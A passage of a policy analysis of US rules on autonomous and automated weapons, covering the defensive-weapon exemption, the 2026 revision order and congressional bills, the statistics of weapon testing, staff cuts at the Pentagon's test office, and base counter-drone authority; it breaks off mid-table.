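The weapon can be some distance from what it protects. One ship can shoot down a missile heading for another, and a battery can defend a base from outside the fence. A separate clause exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels on operations. It also limits them to materiel targets, but it does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. These conditions are looser even though the case for automatic fire is weaker, since nobody on board would die if the defence failed.

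The glossary defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation". In ordinary military usage, a saturation attack uses more weapons at once than the defenders can deal with one by one. If 20 drones reach a ship within a minute, an operator who has to consider them in turn has three seconds for each, but still counts as supervising the weapon under the exemption.

The exemption removes only the senior review. The service must still test the weapon, have lawyers examine it, train its crews and allow for human judgement. There are also sensible reasons for treating these weapons differently. The armed forces have used them for decades, they fire at whatever is attacking, and their operators are often the people who would die if the weapons failed.

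The exemption's main weakness is that it depends on the intended target, although the accidents happened because weapons hit the wrong things. An airliner or a friendly fighter is also equipment, with people inside. Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which probably killed White, fits the exemption or comes very close. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, the captains selected the targets, so both shots were semi-autonomous and exempt for that reason. The directive did not exist in 1988 or 2003, but its current text would not have required a senior review for any of these three engagements.

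A review might have helped with Patriot, because three officials from outside the Army, required to check test results and risks to non-targets, would have had reason to ask about the tracks it misclassified in operational tests. A reviewed weapon also needs fresh approval if it moves into substantially different conditions, whereas an exempt one needs at most further testing. Under today's rules, sending Patriot into airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, as in 2003, would not require review by the senior officials either.

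### Four weapons under the rules

The same equipment can fall into different categories, depending on how its owners intend to use it.

| Weapon and intended use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing automatically at missiles that threaten its crew | Operator-supervised | Exempt |
| Base defence system firing automatically at incoming rockets | Operator-supervised | Exempt |
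| The same system firing automatically at people near the fence | Operator-supervised | Necessary |
| Loitering munition sent against a tank that the operator has chosen | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Loitering munition sent to find any tank of one model | Autonomous | Necessary |
| Software that proposes targets for an officer to choose from | Semi-autonomous at most | Unnecessary |
| Software that chooses targets and orders weapons to fire | Autonomous, if it counts as a weapon system | Disputed |

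Phalanx, a ship's gun, is the clearest case, and it meets every condition for the exemption when it fires automatically at a missile. A crew can switch on "hold fire" to move the gun from veto control to approval control without the agreement of any official in Washington.

It is harder to judge whether the exemption should apply to a base defence system when the attackers are slow. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and is detected 5 kilometres from the base takes 100 seconds to arrive, which may be enough time for a person to approve the shot. The exemption does not require a military service to show that waiting for a person's approval would have been too slow. It also covers installations "with personnel", so an unattended radar station would not qualify, and it is unclear whether soldiers camped in the open would. Pressure to field these weapons quickly is growing, and Defense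 Secretary Pete Hegseth has issued guidance to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it dives on a target. Just Security describes several that are close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a chosen target after losing the radio link, but a person flew them until the final dive. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. Because the exemption depends on intended use, such a weapon is exempt as long as its owners intend no autonomous mode. If they later add one, it needs the review. Israel's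 Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, would probably count as autonomous, because "any enemy radar" is a class of targets rather than a particular group.

The definition is unclear when targets move. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 20 kilometres per hour, a tank could be anywhere within nearly 7 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 140 square kilometres. The drones would have to identify which tanks there belonged to the original formation. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon that cannot keep to its commander's intentions to stop or ask for more input. But it does not settle whether a search over 140 square kilometres still counts as attacking the group that the operator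 selected.

The largest dispute is over targeting software. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people read the directive as if it covered only the drone or missile that strikes. They say the Pentagon should also define software as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike, because such software selects and engages targets too. The text gives the usual reading some support, since it excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is "not a weapon system". But CSIS is right about systems that can order a launch. An Aegis ship's weapons control computer stays on the ship, yet it is plainly part of the weapon, and moving the same function to a distant server would not make it less dangerous.

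CSIS would go further and include any software agent whose actions can lead to a killing. That would cover many programs that only sort intelligence, and reviewers could hardly examine them all closely. A narrower rule could cover software that can order fire without a person's consent, but it would miss programs that recommend targets faster than people can check them. According to NOTUS, the AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers presumably shared the approvals, so each may have had much longer than that to decide. But the directive treats a hurried approval the same as a carefully considered one.

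### The changes of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on artificial intelligence for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It came a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which was partly over the use of Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons.

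The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. This is weaker than the directive's requirement that the operator of an operator-supervised weapon be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. For example, a crew that switches off a faulty system after it has shot down a friendly aircraft has taken corrective action. If the update replaced the directive's wording with the memorandum's, responding to a mistake only after the damage was done could count as supervision.

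A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. They included how the new version would prevent friendly fire, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had told those countries about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also raised the possibility that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident so that the host country would expel American forces. Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS the following week, before the deadline.

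Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition as a Pentagon official, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they deploy. The Army's decision to use Patriot in the 2003 Iraq War despite its test results is a reason to trust them less.

The Pentagon had published no update by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 edition remained the latest public version. The Pentagon may have issued an update in secret, and the memorandum has a classified annex.

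The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put some of these rules into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, would make the review process a legal requirement and set standards for human judgement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would need to have:

- supervision by human operators, who receive adequate data on what the weapon is doing
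- a way to intervene or end an engagement, and a fail-safe that returns the weapon to manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- compliance with international law, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The draft would also set up a central repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's office of operational testing would check whether weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

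The rule on ending engagements adds little for time-critical defence, because an exempt weapon must already have an operator who can stop it. The rule sets no minimum time for the operator to do so. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Mark Kelly, guaranteed human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design". The committee adopted substantial parts of the bill. Such a qualification is realistic for a missile that leaves no time for a decision, but it also lets a designer justify a weak veto by citing the system's speed.

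The records and the repository would help more. Analysts still disagree about why the Patriot computer near Karbala reported a ballistic missile, and fuller records might have settled the question. A repository could have preserved the reports of Patriot's near misses in the 1991 Gulf War. But the Army already had much of this information, and a repository helps only if someone reads it. The people who write training courses and set automatic modes would need access to it, as well as Congress.

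Putting the rules into law would also make them harder to change. A Deputy Secretary of Defense can rewrite the directive without a vote, and even Horowitz thought Congress could usefully protect the human role by statute. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told NOTUS that the drawback is that new technology can overtake a policy within six months. A law could address this by setting the duties to supervise, record and report, and leaving technical standards to the Pentagon.

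None of these rules was law by early December. The Senate's bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 with 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a final version for both chambers (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. Congress still had to pass the bill, and the President had to sign it.

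Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, with a first capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo states that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if it does not.

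### How much the directive restricts

The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, although many people take it for a ban. According to Just Security, for example, the natural reading of the directive is that the armed forces do not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the text supports only the weaker claim that such weapons need approval or a waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive exists so that the department can develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them.

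This supports the view that the directive enables more than it restricts. It gives the services a recognised route to approval and exempts many of their existing weapons from review. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that before the 2023 edition, about ten years after the policy began, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review. The services may have avoided autonomous designs because the review looked daunting, in which case the directive restricted them a good deal. Or they may not have needed the review because their weapons were semi-autonomous or defensive. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

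Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticised both the waiver and the secrecy. The waiver is a gap, but it matters little for ships' guns and missile batteries, which are exempt from senior review without one. Secrecy matters more for these weapons because, without that review, the public has to trust that each service has correctly judged its weapon to be exempt, tested it and given its crews the results. When DefenseScoop asked about reviews of specific weapons, the spokesperson declined to comment.

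The Pentagon has good reason to keep some details secret, since an enemy who knew when a defence fails could plan an attack around it. But it could publish each year how many weapons went through the review, how many the services declared exempt and how many received waivers, without revealing anything about how a particular weapon works. It could also have someone outside the service check a sample of the exemptions, which would take far less time than fully reviewing every system and would not slow any weapon's response to an attack.

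## What tests can show about an automated weapon before it is deployed

The Pentagon's directive requires the armed services to test automated weapons realistically, including those exempt from senior review, but it sets no maximum error rate. Tests find many faults before deployment, but they can seldom show that a serious error is as rare as it needs to be, because that could take hundreds of thousands of trials. The US Navy completed three trials on the test ship it used for the defences of its newest aircraft carrier.

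### What each kind of test reveals

Testing usually starts with the developer and moves towards the conditions of combat. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, describes the American stages. In American law, "live fire testing" covers only the damage a weapon does and how well a ship or vehicle survives a hit. Firing interceptors at target missiles is a separate exercise that can be part of either developer or operational testing.

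| Source of evidence | How testers obtain it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | Contractors, laboratories and government engineers try the parts, then the whole | Faults in design, software and connections | Mistakes by ordinary crews |
| Simulation | Computers run models of the weapon, the attackers and the surroundings | Performance in many scenarios that would be too costly or dangerous to stage | Anything the models leave out |
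| Live firings | Real interceptors engage targets that imitate enemy weapons | Whether the whole sequence works, from detection to hit | Rare errors, because firings are few |
| Operational testing | An independent agency has ordinary crews use the weapon in realistic conditions | How people and equipment perform together | The surprise and fear of a real attack |
| Monitoring after fielding | Units record what happens in service | Rare errors and unforeseen conditions | Errors that nobody records |

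Simulation depends on the other kinds of evidence. One Navy model, built on decades of data, has cut the number of live tests needed by at least half, according to GAO. But when the Navy set off explosions near the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford in 2021, it found design flaws that simulation and component tests had missed. Pentagon rules therefore require engineers to check a model against reality and state its margin of error before testers rely on it.

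The Navy has its own operational test force. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, is separate from the services that want the weapons. It approves the Navy force's test plans, judges whether the tests were adequate, and reports to Congress and the defense secretary.

### Testing the Ford's defences on a ship without a crew

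The Ford's combat system combines radars, an electronic warfare receiver, two types of interceptor missile and the Ship Self-Defense System, which can fire automatically under rules that the crew has entered. The Navy wants to know the system's chance of destroying every missile in a raid. DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise* describes a trial design in three phases:

- Testers fire imitation anti-ship missiles at a remotely controlled ship carrying the same combat system.
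- They fire at the new ship itself, with its crew aboard and under tighter safety limits.
- They simulate many more attacks, using models that they have checked against the live firings.

The remotely controlled ship is the Paul F. Foster, a former destroyer that the Navy has used for this purpose since 2006. With nobody aboard, testers can let a target come much closer than they could with a crewed ship. The annual reports give this record for the Ford:

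| Date | Trial | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | First of four planned on the test ship | Command system managed tracks, applied its rules and launched at subsonic targets well |
| August 2020 | Second on the test ship | Good tracking and correct choice of weapons, but some interceptors missed |
| December 2020 | Third on the test ship, against supersonic targets | Not public |
| Cancelled | Fourth on the test ship | The Navy had not made the necessary software changes |
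| Early 2025 | Series of firings aboard the Ford | Not held because the ship needed unplanned maintenance |

DOT&E found this testing inadequate to assess the defence against supersonic missiles or manoeuvring subsonic ones, and noted that the three completed trials had departed from the approved plan. The Navy had also expected to use the results of ten trials of the destroyer USS Zumwalt. Engineers then redesigned the Zumwalt's combat system so heavily that its results no longer applied to the Ford, and the Navy added no trials to replace them.

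The Navy still learned a lot from the few trials. In August 2020 the command system worked correctly, but reports from the electronic warfare receiver interfered with the engagements, and several other problems caused interceptors to miss. DOT&E found that in separate tests at sea the receiver created unwanted tracks, which could make the ship fire more missiles than it needed. False tracks can also endanger people. One probably contributed to the death of the American pilot near Karbala in 2003.

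Independent reporting matters because a manufacturer may describe a test more favourably. Seapower's *First Dual Target Test of Ford-Class CVN Integrated Combat System*, based on a company release, reports Raytheon's statement that its system located, classified, tracked and engaged two targets in a final developer test. DOT&E wrote that in the latest developer test, which may have been the same one, the radar and the tracking network failed to keep tracking one target in a raid that was harder than planned. Both accounts could be true, since a system can engage a target and later lose it, but a commander could learn what might go wrong only from DOT&E's account.

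The Navy also postponed a test firing for the amphibious ship USS America for more than a year over concerns about poor performance. When the firing took place on the test ship in April 2016, the medium-range interceptors destroyed none of their targets, and a timing fault prevented the launch of a full salvo. DOT&E called the Navy's reluctance "troubling" because it left unknown both how well the ships could defend themselves and what caused any weakness. The America deployed in July 2017, six months before the Navy finished the simulation phase, according to DOT&E.

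Testing of other ships has similar gaps. One version of the Ship Self-Defense System has had only one of its nine operational tests, in 2016. The Navy does not plan to hold the other eight, although DOT&E reports that it will keep four of the ships that carry it until 2033. The Zumwalt class completed its simulated raids in May 2025, two months after one of its ships deployed, according to DOT&E's *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer*.

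The Ford deployed in May 2023, earlier than its test plan had envisaged. DOT&E's latest report, *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*, states that the Navy had not rescheduled the test firings it missed in 2025 and that most fixes for known faults in the combat system were unfunded. Without those firings, engineers cannot properly check the simulation meant to cover the remaining threats.

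The test ship is nearly 50 years old, has not been in dry dock since 2012, and may not last much longer. GAO's auditors heard that a low-pressure water jet had blown a hole in one of its tanks during cleaning. The Navy expects to retire it in fiscal year 2029 and has not settled on a replacement. Acquisition officials told GAO that they had no formal requirement for such a ship after that year, but testers said that they would still need one. An earlier plan for a second ship, to test Aegis, failed. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon ordered the Navy to pay for it in 2016, and that the Navy complied at first but then removed the money.

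These trials also leave out friendly fire almost entirely. The public accounts describe targets that imitate missiles, drones and small boats, but none that imitate friendly fighters or airliners, although Rear Admiral Fogarty had proposed imitation airliners after the Vincennes case.

### How many trials would be enough

Suppose that a weapon has the same unknown probability p of failing in every trial, and that the result of one trial has no influence on another. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

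p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. A weapon that failed more often than this would pass all n tests less than one time in 20. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

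Even if all three of the Ford's trials had succeeded, the results would have been compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a system that fails in six raids out of ten. Success in all four planned trials and the ten borrowed from the Zumwalt would have lowered this upper bound on the failure rate to 19 per cent. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 299 trials if none fails and 473 if one does.

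A failure rate of 1 per cent would be excellent for an interceptor but terrible for a system that distinguishes friends from enemies, because friendly aircraft are much more common than attacks. Even at an error rate of 1 in 100,000, a million encounters with friendly aircraft would produce ten expected errors, and Patriot units may well have had more than a million such encounters in 2003.

Testers can measure this kind of error without firing a missile, by connecting the weapon to its radar, disabling the launcher and recording how the computer labels ordinary air traffic. At 1,700 flights a week, roughly the number that passed through the Omani control centre near the Vincennes in 1988, they would reach 300,000 flights in about three and a half years. Using several test sites or replaying recordings through the software would shorten this. The method is far cheaper than live firings, but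 it tests the computer on peacetime airliners flying regular routes, which are the easiest friendly aircraft to recognise.

Engineers judge a weapon by more than its number of successful trials. They know the physics of a missile, test its parts thousands of times and understand why most failures happen. This knowledge can justify more confidence than three trials would on their own. It helps least with faults that arise between parts, or between people and equipment, such as the stray IFF reply on the Vincennes and the false tracks from neighbouring Patriot radars.

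### Why real trials show less than the formula suggests

The formula assumes independent trials, but real trials often repeat one another. Suppose testers run ten scenarios 30 times each without a failure. If the software always reacts to a scenario in the same way, the 300 runs provide only as much information as ten, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Testers learn more from a limited budget by varying the height, speed, weather, jamming and nearby aircraft, which is why DOT&E favours statistical planning of the whole series.

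Enemies can also choose the conditions in which a weapon has to work. Software might misidentify 1 object in 100,000 in ordinary conditions but 1 in 100 under a certain kind of jamming. If jamming occurs in 1 per cent of the trials, the overall error rate is about 1 in 9,000. An enemy who learns of the weakness and jams half the time raises the rate to 1 in 200 without any change to the weapon. Testers can miss such a weakness if they lack the right equipment. The Navy failed to develop a target that imitates a certain type of multi-stage supersonic missile, so DOT&E could not assess USS America's defence against it.

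Crews in a trial know that an attack is coming, usually know the day, and know that the range is clear of airliners. The test ship is uncrewed for safety, so its trials cannot show whether tired people would notice a false track or stop a wrong engagement. Surprise exercises with long quiet periods and mostly friendly traffic would show more about how crews use a veto, and they need no live missiles. However, they would be tedious and take up a lot of the crews' time, and crews would still know that no real missile was coming.

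A software update can make earlier test results obsolete. The next carrier, the John F. Kennedy, will have a different radar and a newer version of the Ship Self-Defense System, so the Ford's results will apply to it only in part. DOT&E describes how the Navy also has to revise its test plans for successive versions of Aegis hardware and software. Engineers cannot repeat every trial after every change, but they can record tests and incidents and replay them through each new version. This catches old errors that return, but not new errors in situations that nobody recorded.

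### Weapons that use learned models

Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System apply rules that people wrote and testers can read. A learned model, by contrast, gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers might train one on thousands of radar or camera recordings of drones and birds, and it could then tell most of them apart without anyone being able to state the rule it follows. Testers therefore learn less from inspecting a learned model and depend more on trials.

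Testers must try the model on examples that the engineers did not use to train it. Even then, a good score applies only to similar examples. If every bird in the collection comes from one coast and every drone from one manufacturer, the model may have learned to recognise the coast or the manufacturer. Retraining the model on new examples to correct one mistake can change its answers elsewhere, including in cases where it used to be right, so testers must either repeat the old trials or restart their count of trials without errors.

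American guidance on these points mostly covers procedure. The directive calls for plans to test AI-enabled weapons realistically and to monitor changes in their data after fielding. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) discusses AI only in general terms. It calls for better test ranges, more staff with the right skills, and proper surveys of operators' workload and frustration, and announces an overhaul of the Pentagon's test policy and manuals.

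Britain's rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI across the ministry, from office software to weapons, and cover each system from planning to retirement. Project teams must assess the ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The American directive's requirements depend on who selects the target and what the weapon is for, whereas those in JSP 936 depend on whether a system uses AI and how risky it is. A ship's gun with a learned classifier would come under the British rules even if it fired only at missiles, but a gun with hand-written targeting rules might not, although it could make the same mistake. Neither government prescribes a number of trials or a maximum error rate.

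Setting a single figure for identification errors across all weapons would make little sense, because more errors are acceptable from a gun on a lone ship in mid-ocean than from a battery beside an airport. But officials could require each programme to state its own figure, the number of trials behind it and the conditions those trials covered. An officer deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode could use this information far more easily than an assurance that the system is reliable.

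### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or that the law did not require, and to dismiss civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the civilian posts before and after:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
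| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Everything else | 41 | 16 | 26 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the cut as nearly 100 civilian posts. According to GAO, the office lost 59 of 89 posts and later regained 15.

The office also cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later, though some of the reduction came from merging entries rather than ending oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly four. According to Breaking Defense, GAO found that remaining staff had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well, and warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO concluded that the staff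 cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight".

A reasonable argument for Hegseth's order is that each service already has an operational test agency, and a second set of officials can slow a programme by asking for more testing. The services can still hold trials after the cuts, but their testers belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, and the postponed trial for the America shows how that can influence what gets tested. Oversight also takes more work when weapons reach troops quickly. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of the Pentagon's fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require such oversight explicitly, since an order to keep only legally required functions leaves it open to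 cuts.

DOT&E's results for fiscal year 2025, which cover weapons of every kind, do not suggest that outside checks had become unnecessary. The office rated 16 of 26 test efforts adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. It found only four of the 11 weapons it could fully assess (36 per cent) to be effective in operation, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years, though with so few weapons the drop could easily be due to chance. In ten of its 28 evaluations, it lacked the data to fully judge at least one aspect of performance.

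The testing record has also become harder for the public to find. The watchdog group POGO reported that the office had removed links to 25 years of annual reports, and POGO published copies itself. The most useful findings on ship self-defence were already classified. That is defensible where they would show an enemy how to get past a ship's defences. But fleet commanders need those findings, and GAO found that some Navy organisations responsible for crews and training had little contact with the testers and felt poorly informed about results. GAO recommended giving the fleet a regular place in test planning, and the Navy disagreed.

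### Turning test results into limits on use

Tests help most when commanders use them to decide where an automatic mode may operate. The expected number of wrong engagements is the error rate multiplied by the number of encounters. If 299 trials without an error have shown that a system misidentifies fewer than 1 in 100 friendly aircraft, the expected number could still be as high as 100 if the system is left on automatic through 10,000 encounters. If commanders instead close the airspace and switch on the mode for ten minutes, during which five friendly aircraft stray into range, the expected number is at most 0.05, which is 2,000 times lower for the same software.

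DOT&E describes part of its task as finding out in which conditions a weapon performs well and in which it is deficient. Commanders could turn such findings into rules like these:

| Invented test finding | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| The software often labels descending aircraft as missiles | Approval control for any track with that flight path |
| Nearby radars create false tracks | No automatic fire unless a different type of sensor confirms the object |
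| Nobody has tested the system near airliners | Automatic mode only in closed airspace |
| The system has not met supersonic missiles in trials | Automatic fire allowed, but ships stay further from the coast or sail with an escort |
| Engineers have just changed the classifier | Approval control until they have replayed earlier tests |

The entry on supersonic missiles differs from the others because the ship has no better option than automatic fire once such a missile is close. Forbidding it would not protect anyone, so commanders must reduce the chance that the crew will have to depend on it.

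Each combination of target, place and mode needs its own evidence. If testers divide 300 clean trials equally among ten conditions, each condition has 30, which gives an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on its failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. Testers should therefore concentrate on the conditions in which commanders most want to use the automatic mode, and leave the rest under approval control.

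Someone must also be responsible for the limits. A local crew should always be free to tighten them, for instance when its IFF equipment fails, but only a level of command that receives the test results is in a position to loosen them. Engineers can build some limits into the software, so that the automatic mode will not start outside a permitted area. This prevents a hurried mistake, but it could leave a crew defenceless if the navigation equipment fails or an attack comes from an unexpected direction. A written order is easier to override in an emergency, but also easier to forget. An order restricting Patriot's automatic fire in 2003 would have helped only if the people who wrote it had known what operational tests had already shown about misclassified tracks.

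### Learning from weapons already in service

Supporters of faster fielding argue that the best test of a weapon is restricted use by real units. Formal testing can take so long that it loses much of its value. The test phases for the Ford began in 2014 and may continue into 2027, by which time its radar and the threats will have changed. Troops under attack may also prefer an imperfect defence to none. DOT&E itself plans to use more data from troops using early versions of weapons.

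The argument is strongest for identification errors, because a weapon in service encounters so many aircraft. Suppose 50 batteries each track 200 friendly aircraft a day with the automatic mode running but unable to fire. The software records which aircraft it would have engaged, and analysts compare the recordings with flight plans. They would have 300,000 encounters in 30 days, more than any test range could stage, and these would involve real weather, faulty transponders and tired crews. If the error rate is low enough, commanders can permit automatic fire against one type of target in one area, and widen the permission as evidence accumulates.

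Early fielding has often been less careful than this. DOT&E says test evidence fell short in 2025 partly because systems were fielded early without operational testing. The Navy deployed the Ford with known faults and then did not fund most of the fixes, which suggests that pressure to correct a weapon can fade once it is in service. The Navy's new long-range anti-radar missile succeeded in one of three tests in fiscal year 2025, FlightGlobal reports, but the Navy is due to declare it ready for initial use before the main operational trials.

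Restricted fielding also produces evidence only if units record what happened, including near misses and engagements that an operator stopped. If a crew corrects the software's mistakes without recording them, its records will make the automatic mode look safer than it is. GAO also identified a weakness in the test office's reliance on a contractor to manage its store of test data, and asked whether the Pentagon should build its own.

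Recording what the software would have done cannot show whether an interceptor would have hit, or how the system would perform against a raid of ten missiles. The Navy still needs live firings at close range to test these. This is hard to reconcile with retiring its only suitable test ship before choosing a successor.

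## Defending bases against drones: authority moved down to local commanders

The pressure to field weapons quickly is especially strong when defending American bases against small drones. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has given base commanders wider authority to act against drones over the United States, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made it harder for officials to refuse or delay the commanders' requests. In February 2026 the use of an anti-drone laser near El Paso, Texas, led the civil aviation regulator to close the city's airspace.

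### The drones and the weapons against them

Unexplained drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia in 2023, and others later appeared over several American facilities in Britain, according to The War Zone's *This Is The New ‘Counter-Drone Strategy’ Just Unveiled By Pentagon*. Incursions over domestic bases surged again in 2026. Vincent writes that some reportedly involved coordinated swarms that stayed in the air for long periods, and that officials feared foreign powers were using them for surveillance.

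Bases abroad face open attack. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 strikes, claimed by Iran or its allies, that damaged or destroyed structures at 26 sites containing American equipment. The count includes both drone and missile strikes, and it is a poor guide to the danger in Virginia or Texas, where most drones are legal. By December 2024, owners had registered more than a million drones with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator.

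| Response | How it stops a drone | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Blocks the control link or satellite navigation | Can disrupt the radios and navigation of passing aircraft |
| Taking control | Sends commands that the drone obeys | Small, but works only on drones whose signals the defender can imitate |
| Interceptor drone | Rams the drone or catches it in a net | Falling wreckage, or a collision with another aircraft |
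| Gun | Hits it with bullets or shells | Rounds that miss come down elsewhere |
| Laser | Burns through the casing or blinds the camera | The beam continues past the target |

Computers do part of the work in many of these weapons. In May 2026 Air Force security troops in Wyoming practised with the SMASH 2000L, a computerised rifle sight, against balloons hanging from a drone. The shooter marks a target and squeezes the trigger, and the sight holds back the shot until it calculates that the bullet will hit. The Army's AMP-HEL is a 20-kilowatt laser on a vehicle. The beam has to stay on one spot of a moving drone long enough to burn it, which is too fine a task for a human hand, so software does the close tracking after an operator has chosen the target. Both weapons are under approval control. (Even in an automatic mode, such a weapon could qualify for the Pentagon's exemption for defensive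 systems, because a drone is equipment.)

### Who could authorise a response before December 2025

The standing right of self-defence applies at every American base, but a drone that merely hovers over a runway may not be committing a hostile act or showing hostile intent. A base needed the powers in section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code to jam, seize or destroy such a drone. Congress passed that section in 2016, and it gives the powers to the Secretary of Defense, who may authorise others to use them.

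The U.S. Code, as it stood until December 2025, limited the powers to facilities directly connected with nine missions, such as nuclear deterrence, missile defence and weapons testing. In August 2018 the Pentagon passed the job of listing these facilities to the Army, Navy and Air Force. By May 2025 the services and the Pentagon's policy office were keeping separate lists that differed on which bases qualified, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026).

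The Inspector General's staff visited ten sites that had had drone incursions and found more than 20 policy documents, some of them contradictory. A qualifying base still needed approval to operate its counter-drone equipment, and it could request approval only after buying and fielding the equipment, testing it in an operational setting, and consulting the FAA and the communications regulator. A commander could therefore spend heavily on a jammer without knowing whether the base would be allowed to use it. Many bases had no approval. At one Navy shipbuilding office, the guards were contractors, and the law did not allow contractors to operate such equipment.

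These delays occurred long before any drone appeared. A calculation like the one for ships gives an estimate of the time available once a drone does appear. Suppose the defenders must stop a drone 500 metres from what they are protecting and need 30 seconds to track and hit it. A drone detected at 3 kilometres and flying at 15 metres per second leaves about 137 seconds for decisions, enough for nine approvals of 15 seconds each. One detected at 5 kilometres and flying at 50 metres per second leaves 60 seconds, enough for four. A drone launched from a van a kilometre away and flying at 20 metres per second leaves no time for any approval. This last case is realistic, since Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in 2025 with drones hidden in trucks nearby.

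### What base commanders may do now

In December 2024, Congress ordered the Pentagon to issue clearer guidance within 120 days. Hegseth signed it on 8 December 2025, more than seven months after the deadline. The guidance replaces about ten older memoranda, according to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. On 18 December 2025, an amendment to section 130i widened the law itself.

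| Subject | Earlier rule | Rule since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
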